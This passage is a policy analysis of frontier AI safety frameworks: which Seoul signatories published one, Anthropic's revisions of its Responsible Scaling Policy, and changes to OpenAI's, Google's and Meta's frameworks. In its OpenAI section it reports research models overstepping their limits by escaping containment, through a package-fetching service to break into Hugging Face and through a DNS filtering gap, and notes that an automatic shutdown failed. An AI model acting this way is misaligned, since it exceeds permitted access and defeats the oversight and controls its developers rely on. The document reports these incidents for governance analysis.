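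The other six companies fulfilled every component, but the highest grade among them was a B-, which went to Anthropic. According to the tracker, every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own or deceive their developers. The grades reflect an advocacy group's judgement of what a good policy contains, so a company could more reasonably dispute a C than a finding that it had published nothing.

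### Why the deadline was easier to keep than the frameworks

The promise to publish was about as enforceable as a voluntary promise can be under the inequality C ≤ p × L + B. C was small because writing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. The chance of detection, p, was close to 1, because people could tell a company was late without arguing over the promise's wording. A missing document is obvious, and METR keeps a public list of the companies without one.

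The duties inside a framework are harder to enforce. A company that holds back a finished model can lose its lead over its rivals. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a duty applies yet, because that depends on the company's own tests and how it interprets its own thresholds. xAI's MASK rule was a rare case in which the public knew both the limit and the score, and the company still had a defense. Gallagher describes disputes at OpenAI and Google in February 2026 that were also about whether a framework's requirements applied to a particular release.

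In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's survey answers. xAI returned no survey for the 2026 index, and the entry changed to "implementation is in progress". Outsiders have little basis for judging which description is accurate.

Eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep even the easy promise to publish a framework in full. If the promise took little effort to keep and a breach was almost certain to be noticed, those companies must have expected to lose even less by being caught. Mistral missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country and appears to have faced no penalty. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Belonging to an association of peers may make a missed promise more embarrassing, though the Forum's members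 also include the companies that had frameworks before they were asked for them.

A sceptic can go further and argue that companies met the deadline because meeting it committed them to so little. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks in December 2025 gives this argument some support:

| Element of the Seoul pledge | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
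| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Cohere published on time or nearly so, but its framework had none of them. Twelve of the twenty companies therefore succeeded if publication is the test, but only six did if the document must contain the central elements of the pledge.

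The wording of some frameworks weakens them further. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta's framework, as first published, committed the company to protecting its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Microsoft committed to publishing changes to its framework "where appropriate", although in Seoul it had promised public updates, with reasons, whenever its approach changed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found that it is hard to tell from such documents whether companies have kept their commitments.

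Even a weak framework gives outsiders something to cite when they criticise a company, though the sceptic is right that publication proves little about conduct. Before August 2025 nobody could have accused xAI of releasing a model above its own limit, because it had not published a limit. The companies that broke the promise by publishing nothing have avoided this kind of criticism altogether.

### What governments did about the missing frameworks

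Tech Monitor reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge when the companies signed it, but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. The pledge had no penalty for breaking it and no designated person or body to check compliance. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, to add the four new signatories. MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment that day and got no response. Neither host government appears to have published a list of who met the deadline, and there is no sign that the companies that missed it were held accountable at the Paris summit or a later one.

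In August 2026, the European Commission used its enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time to demand safety information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the companies it had written to. A signatory's failure to publish a framework in 2025 played no part in the reported demands.

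In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted a new White House pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan for independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the developers that agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British-American nonprofit, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Every company named in the two reports had already published a framework under the Seoul pledge, unlike the six that had published nothing.

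## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing more powerful models if the required safeguards were not ready. The commitment stayed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for 29 months, until the company removed it on 24 February 2026. The removal could weaken other companies' promises too, because many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

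### How the 2023 policy worked

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards.

| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
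| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be of practical use; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves, rules on use, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and act alone | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat; tests in which experts fail to get dangerous help from the model |
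| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic would define this before it trained an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined |

A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic had to have the security measures ready before it trained a model at a given level, and the other safeguards before anyone used it. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

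To get enough warning to pause in time, the company promised to test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also aimed to set the tests to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that danger point were 600 units, the tests would trigger a warning at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would next be tested at 396 and would trigger the warning then, still well short of 600.

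The policy included five sample tasks for testing whether a model could act alone. In one, the model had to build a working imitation of Anthropic's service that secretly collected customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the policy's warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

If a model triggered a test and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company could write a better test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.

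Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. This would have made the promise to pause easier to keep, because Anthropic would already have told its investors to expect a delay and would have had the cash to survive one.

### Three revisions in 2024 and 2025

The first rewrite, version 2.0, took effect in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still ruled out training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, but the company gave itself more freedom in how it tested them:

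- The time limit between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had made its staff test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. (It also disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late.)
- The sixfold margin went, because Anthropic had concluded that the science was too immature to support a precise figure.
- Anthropic no longer had to use tests specified in advance. It could argue from whatever evidence it thought best that a model was far enough below a threshold.
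- Signs that a model could copy itself and act alone no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically. They triggered more testing.

The third change also made the policy stricter in one respect. The 2023 text required stronger safeguards once a model's test results triggered them. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below the threshold, or else treat it as dangerous.

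Anthropic also dropped its promise about finances, and instead committed to writing procedures for pausing and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about a possible pause. The changelog lists many smaller edits but not this one. Of all the changes to the policy, this one best fits the verdict "dropped without announcement".

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in the newsletter Obsolete, said that the company had released the model "without meeting requirements it previously promised". That is correct if it refers to the 2023 requirements. By the time of the release, Anthropic had published the thresholds at which it expected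 to need ASL-4 safeguards, but not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised or a description of the safeguards themselves.

The word "quietly" is only partly accurate. In the changelog to version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define these tests in advance, and argued that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. However, Anthropic's (2026) public page of policy updates describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and does not mention the abandoned commitment. Obsolete later amended its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from that page, did discuss the change.

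It is also unclear whether the promise had already come due. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic had to define ASL-4 before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Claude Opus 4 came out seven weeks after version 2.1, and outsiders do not know what its tests had shown by 31 March. Version 2.0 had set an easier condition, requiring Anthropic only to check such a model against ASL-4 thresholds before release, and the company said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards. On the public evidence, Anthropic disclosed its revision of the promise, but not prominently.

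Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had to stop theft by all employees except highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a foreign state. The new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider. This group included the employees best placed to steal model weights, those who had standing access to the systems that process them or could request temporary access.

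Anthropic justified the change by saying that ASL-3 addresses the danger that many people with little training might get help with a weapon, and that they are more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through a stolen model. The few employees able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but the company made it just before it had to meet the standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

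### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them, but under the rule introduced in version 2.0, doubt about this was enough reason to apply them. Its announcement, as quoted in a reader's comment on a reposted copy of the *Backpedalling* article, called the step "precautionary and provisional".

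The most visible safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also offered bounties for jailbreaks, vetted the users who needed exemptions and tightened its security. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed the classifiers to comply with the policy, at a reasonable cost to the company.

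This is the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic met a burdensome requirement without waiting for proof that it applied. Anthropic also might not have built the classifiers without the promise, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the company itself. Some other developers have since built similar classifiers. They may have followed Anthropic's example, or all the companies may have had good reasons to build them anyway. Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but they cannot check most of the security measures.

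The episode is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would have paused, because the safeguards were ready when the model was and the company never had to choose between delaying the model and going ahead without them. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve these protections in every version of the policy since, and Williams and Freund agree that it has not lowered any existing safeguard.

### What version 3.0 removed

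Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that description. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
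|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general promise to pause |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | Security against it required once AI dramatically speeds up AI development | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals is acceptable | Threshold removed |
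| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety reports when a model comes out | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher (third row). It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

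A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic public assessment of the overall risk from its models. It covers the most dangerous models that the company uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in it why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders must review the report in some circumstances. Anthropic calls the goals in the roadmap "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade itself on them in public. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of them, which were to launch some ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on data retention.

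These documents give outsiders more information, but they do not require Anthropic to act on it. The company could now report that the risk from a model is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still be in full compliance.

### The amendments of April to July 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

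- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** added that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it, and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It now asks whether a model could replace the few hundred or so specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need.
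- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** required Anthropic to say where it had cut material from a public Risk Report. It also narrowed the group of employees entitled to the complete text, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

Anthropic added the sentence about pausing in version 3.1 after readers asked for clarification, and said the addition did not change the substance. A company is always free to pause, and outsiders cannot enforce the sentence because nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to "strongly consider" pausing.

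The changes to the threshold for automated AI research may matter more, because this threshold now determines when Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply. The company has redefined it twice. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

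Anthropic explained that the second test would not be met if AI tools were dramatically speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it by as much, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and there would be none in that case. AI could therefore do a large share of the research at Anthropic without triggering any promise to delay.

### From an emergency exception to a general condition

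A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not have similar ones. Anthropic's policy first had a very narrow competitor clause in its main text, and each major version expanded it.

| Version | When rivals' conduct could weaken Anthropic's safeguards | What Anthropic would then owe the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, where AI would help to stop it | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
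| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Another developer has crossed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | The strongest safeguards are promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards too | Compare itself with rivals in a Risk Report and describe its efforts to get regulation |

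In 2023, Anthropic had rejected the reasoning behind the later versions. It said in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added. Counting them could lead to a "race to the bottom", it said, and the catastrophic risk posed by other models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too. A year later, another footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards because its own contribution to the risk "would be small".

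Williams and Freund describe the final step as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both limited to models above the threshold for automated research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it can too. Anthropic also promises to try to adopt any better safeguard a rival uses if doing so would cost no more than it cost the rival, but this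 promise does not require a delay.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The original pause commitment covered that situation. Even a race among careful companies may not qualify, because Anthropic must first have strong evidence that all of them are careful, and it concedes it will often lack the information.

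### Anthropic's case for the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it believes the policy largely achieved two of its aims, which were to force the company to build safeguards and to encourage other companies to do the same. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would alert governments and other companies to the danger, and that governments would then help with safeguards too difficult for one company. It gave three reasons why this did not happen.

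It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

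The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". That finding concerns the highest of RAND's five security levels, whereas the security that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations is roughly the fourth. The finding therefore does not show that the fourth level is unachievable, although the old policy left open that a higher level might prove necessary.

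The main argument in the policy itself is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do together. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and those who stopped would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, making eight in all. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to six. If the others become more reckless without a careful rival and each adds three points, the total rises to nine. A pause by one company is harmful only if the others become considerably more reckless without it, or if the research it gives up would have made everyone considerably safer. Anthropic did not estimate either effect in its announcement. Any other developer that considers itself more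 careful than its rivals could use the same argument, and if they all did, none would pause.

Williams and Freund explain that the promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The difficult judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 shows that this was a practical concern. Instead of removing these consequences, Anthropic could have let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

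Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a longer defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the same day. He takes significant responsibility for the change, says he had pushed for it for about a year, and argues that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund add that he considers stronger regulation unlikely.

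The post is candid, but it comes from an interested party. *We're Not Ready*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2023 while helping to get such policies adopted, disclosed a marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in the company. The timeline is also awkward, because if Karnofsky began to press for the change in early 2025, a senior figure was arguing internally against such a commitment while Anthropic was still publishing the words "a public commitment not to train or deploy" in May of that year.

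Karnofsky's post also addresses the objection that Anthropic should have waited until the last possible moment to change the rule, in case its safety work succeeded. Waiting would have kept some pressure on the company. But Anthropic would then have changed the rule with a finished model ready for release, giving outsiders more reason to suspect its motive.

### People who had relied on the promise

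Critics object that others had treated the promise as firm and acted on it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, in contrast to vaguer promises it might have made. The commenter exempts Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent. Another reader disputes this exemption, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments".

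These are personal recollections, but public documents support them. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, argued that campaigners for an AI pause lacked a coherent policy and that good responsible scaling policies were a necessary first step. Someone who accepted that argument might have campaigned for voluntary policies instead of a legal pause. Nobody has measured how many people did, or how many took jobs at Anthropic because of the promise.

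The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make.

Williams and Freund share that worry. They expect some companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, which a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report will not do.

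Even so, their view of the rewrite became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They value the new reporting, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation.

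Their preference for honesty is persuasive if the old promise was already empty. But a company that may have to pause has a reason to start its safety work early, and Anthropic says this pressure produced the ASL-3 safeguards. A promise can have this effect even if the company would eventually have abandoned it.

### Breach, open revision or reserved right

The promise to pause would have applied once Anthropic had a model that needed safeguards the company lacked. No public evidence shows that this had happened by February 2026. The ASL-3 safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had decided two weeks earlier that its newest model was below the next threshold for AI research. Only the company could make that decision, and it admitted how subjective the judgement had become, so outsiders can neither prove a breach nor rule one out.

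Anthropic also had the right to change the policy. The 2023 text required board approval for updates, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In it, Anthropic told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and mentioned a substantial loosening only in connection with an extreme emergency. Anthropic made the change under its general power to amend, rather than under the emergency exception or the broader competitor clause that followed it. The general power had none of their conditions. In version 3.0, Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

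Some defenders go further and say the pause was never unconditional. Williams and Freund point out that the competitor clause of 2024 made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. But Anthropic itself now describes the old policy as one that required acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", so outsiders can hardly be blamed for reading it that way.

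The change therefore counts as "revised openly", with a reservation about how open it was. Anthropic published the new policy, its reasons and Karnofsky's defence on the same day. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version, but the announcement does not contain the word "pause". The changelog entry for the largest rewrite in the policy's history only describes it as comprehensive and links to the announcement.

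The timing fits the first section's point that a promise to stop becomes harder to keep as models approach the threshold. Anthropic could revise its promise with no consequence beyond some criticism.

Anthropic's Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks still stands, and the company arguably met the Seoul condition for changing its approach by explaining version 3.0 publicly. But version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to keep that pledge if a careless rival is close behind.

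## Revised and withdrawn pledges at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI and Google loosened their pause commitments in early 2025, about a year before Anthropic removed its own. Meta published its first such commitment in February 2025 and replaced the document containing it in 2026. OpenAI's case is the most informative because in September 2026 it announced that a model had reached the level at which its framework calls for a halt.

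### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, both before and after safeguards. The grade after safeguards determined what the company could do with the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these grades with two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
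|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is medium or below | Allowed above the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Halt to development | If the risk after safeguards is critical | If a model reaches a Critical threshold, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Dangers that can cause a halt | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; models acting on their own | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI that improves itself |
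| Who decides | Leadership and the board, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, on the group's recommendation; a board committee oversees |
| Going ahead anyway | No competitor clause | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards |

Under its 2023 rule, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its risk grade down to medium. Fortune (2025) summarised the rule as a refusal to release anything above "medium risk", which makes the 2025 change sound larger than it was. The more important change was the loss of the grade itself. If OpenAI had released a model that it graded high after safeguards, anyone could have pointed to the breach. Under the 2025 text, the company's leadership judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, and an outsider who disagrees can offer only a different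 judgement.

OpenAI also shortened the list of dangers that could stop development. In 2023 a model counted as critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with little human help, or get its own weights past the company's security. In 2025 OpenAI moved self-copying to a list of research subjects that do not trigger a halt, because it thought the threat was not well enough understood. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which has a threshold about as high as Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

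The cybersecurity trigger that mattered in 2026 had become easier to reach. In 2023 a model reached the critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Two years later it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The other way to reach that level, planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target, did not change.

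Before making a change under the competitor clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. On paper that is stricter than the clause Anthropic had at the time, which did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the careless developer. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and this requires no public acknowledgement.

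OpenAI announced the competitor clause when it published the new version, but it left another change off its list of revisions, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out. The 2023 text required tests on copies of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular misuse in question. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, which it does not do for most of its products. The closest entry in the changelog is "more detail on our capability elicitation approach".

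It is also unclear who now does the testing and forecasting that OpenAI assigned to its Preparedness team in 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. It had found that it could write files to an internal service for fetching software packages, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

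OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume piece by piece. That same month, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

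In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting for stricter security, while others already met the new requirements. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

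Whether the framework required all this depends on which pause is meant. The halt rule clearly bears on Astra, but it requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model only "until we have specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so the rule can stop development only for as long as the writing takes. (Elsewhere, the framework also requires the safeguards to be good enough during development, again in OpenAI's own judgement.) By mid-August OpenAI had defined stricter requirements for Astra and started to apply them, so it could argue that it had already met the condition for resuming.

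It is also unclear when the rule takes effect. On 7 August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The framework calls for additional safeguards on a model "forecasted to reach" that level, but requires a halt only once a model has reached it. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore slowed Astra before it had to. On a more demanding reading, a company that cannot rule out a Critical capability should stop all work, and some work on Astra continued. To judge whether OpenAI kept its promise fully or only partly, outsiders would need to know when it finished its Critical standard and which Astra runs continued before then, but the August announcement includes neither.

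OpenAI's framework did not require the two-week pause in reinforcement learning across the other models. OpenAI said it wanted time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. The framework does not list an escape from containment as a reason to halt. If information suggests that safeguards are not working, OpenAI promises only to check that information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

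OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in August, two weeks before the verdict on Astra, and that most of the document dated back to 2023. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it announced the rewrite openly, but it was still using rules it had itself called due for revision when it had its first Critical model.

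### Eleven days in September

In the next escape, on 20 September, a research model working on a training question found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. It used the gap to send the question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. The public did not learn of the suspension until several days after it began.

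TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and another two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. In August, about a month earlier, OpenAI had said that its teams were expected to pause an activity if a likely breach of a critical boundary triggered a top-priority alert, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was of that kind, OpenAI missed its own standard by about two hours.

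That standard would have required OpenAI to stop one run. The company stopped far more for eleven days, though no published commitment appears to have required this. It also scrapped that run and planned to train a new model with better alignment, so that it would more reliably do what its developers intend.

OpenAI made commitments afterwards. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star", and said it was still writing a framework to codify the practice. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack the new containment,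 and that they had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings the new practices together. It separates research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Frontier training runs have no internet access. A central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher wrote no stop function into the program. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a model if the evidence for its safety falls short. This commitment comes closer than the 2025 framework to covering what went wrong in July and September, because it applies even if a model has not reached a named level of ability. OpenAI still judges its own decisions, which the Safety Advisory Group may examine at each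 stage and the board's committee oversees.

OpenAI reported that the pauses brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that pauses without being obliged to has shown more willingness to accept such setbacks than one that has only promised to pause. But the pauses were short, OpenAI decided when they ended, and they followed embarrassing public incidents. Stopping also had political value, because by late September the Hugging Face break-in had led to a Senate investigation.

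Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. However, Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

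### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and a second version on 4 February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework that same week.

| Clause | Google, May 2024 | Google, February 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model passes an early-warning test before the safeguards are ready | A model passes such a test and the available safeguards may not be enough | A model would by itself make a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack possible |
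| What the company then does | Puts release or development on hold, or adds measures such as more precise tests | Draws up a response plan, which may include a hold | Stops development |
| What lets it go ahead | The more precise tests show that the model is still below the danger level | Google may make its safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Attackers could do the same with tools that already exist |

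Google's first pledge already had a loophole because the company could respond to a warning by building a better test. That can be sensible, since early-warning tests are meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. The second version weakened the pledge further by making the hold only one possible part of a plan. It also added a competitor clause with fewer conditions than OpenAI's. Google's reasoning was the collective action argument that Anthropic later adopted.

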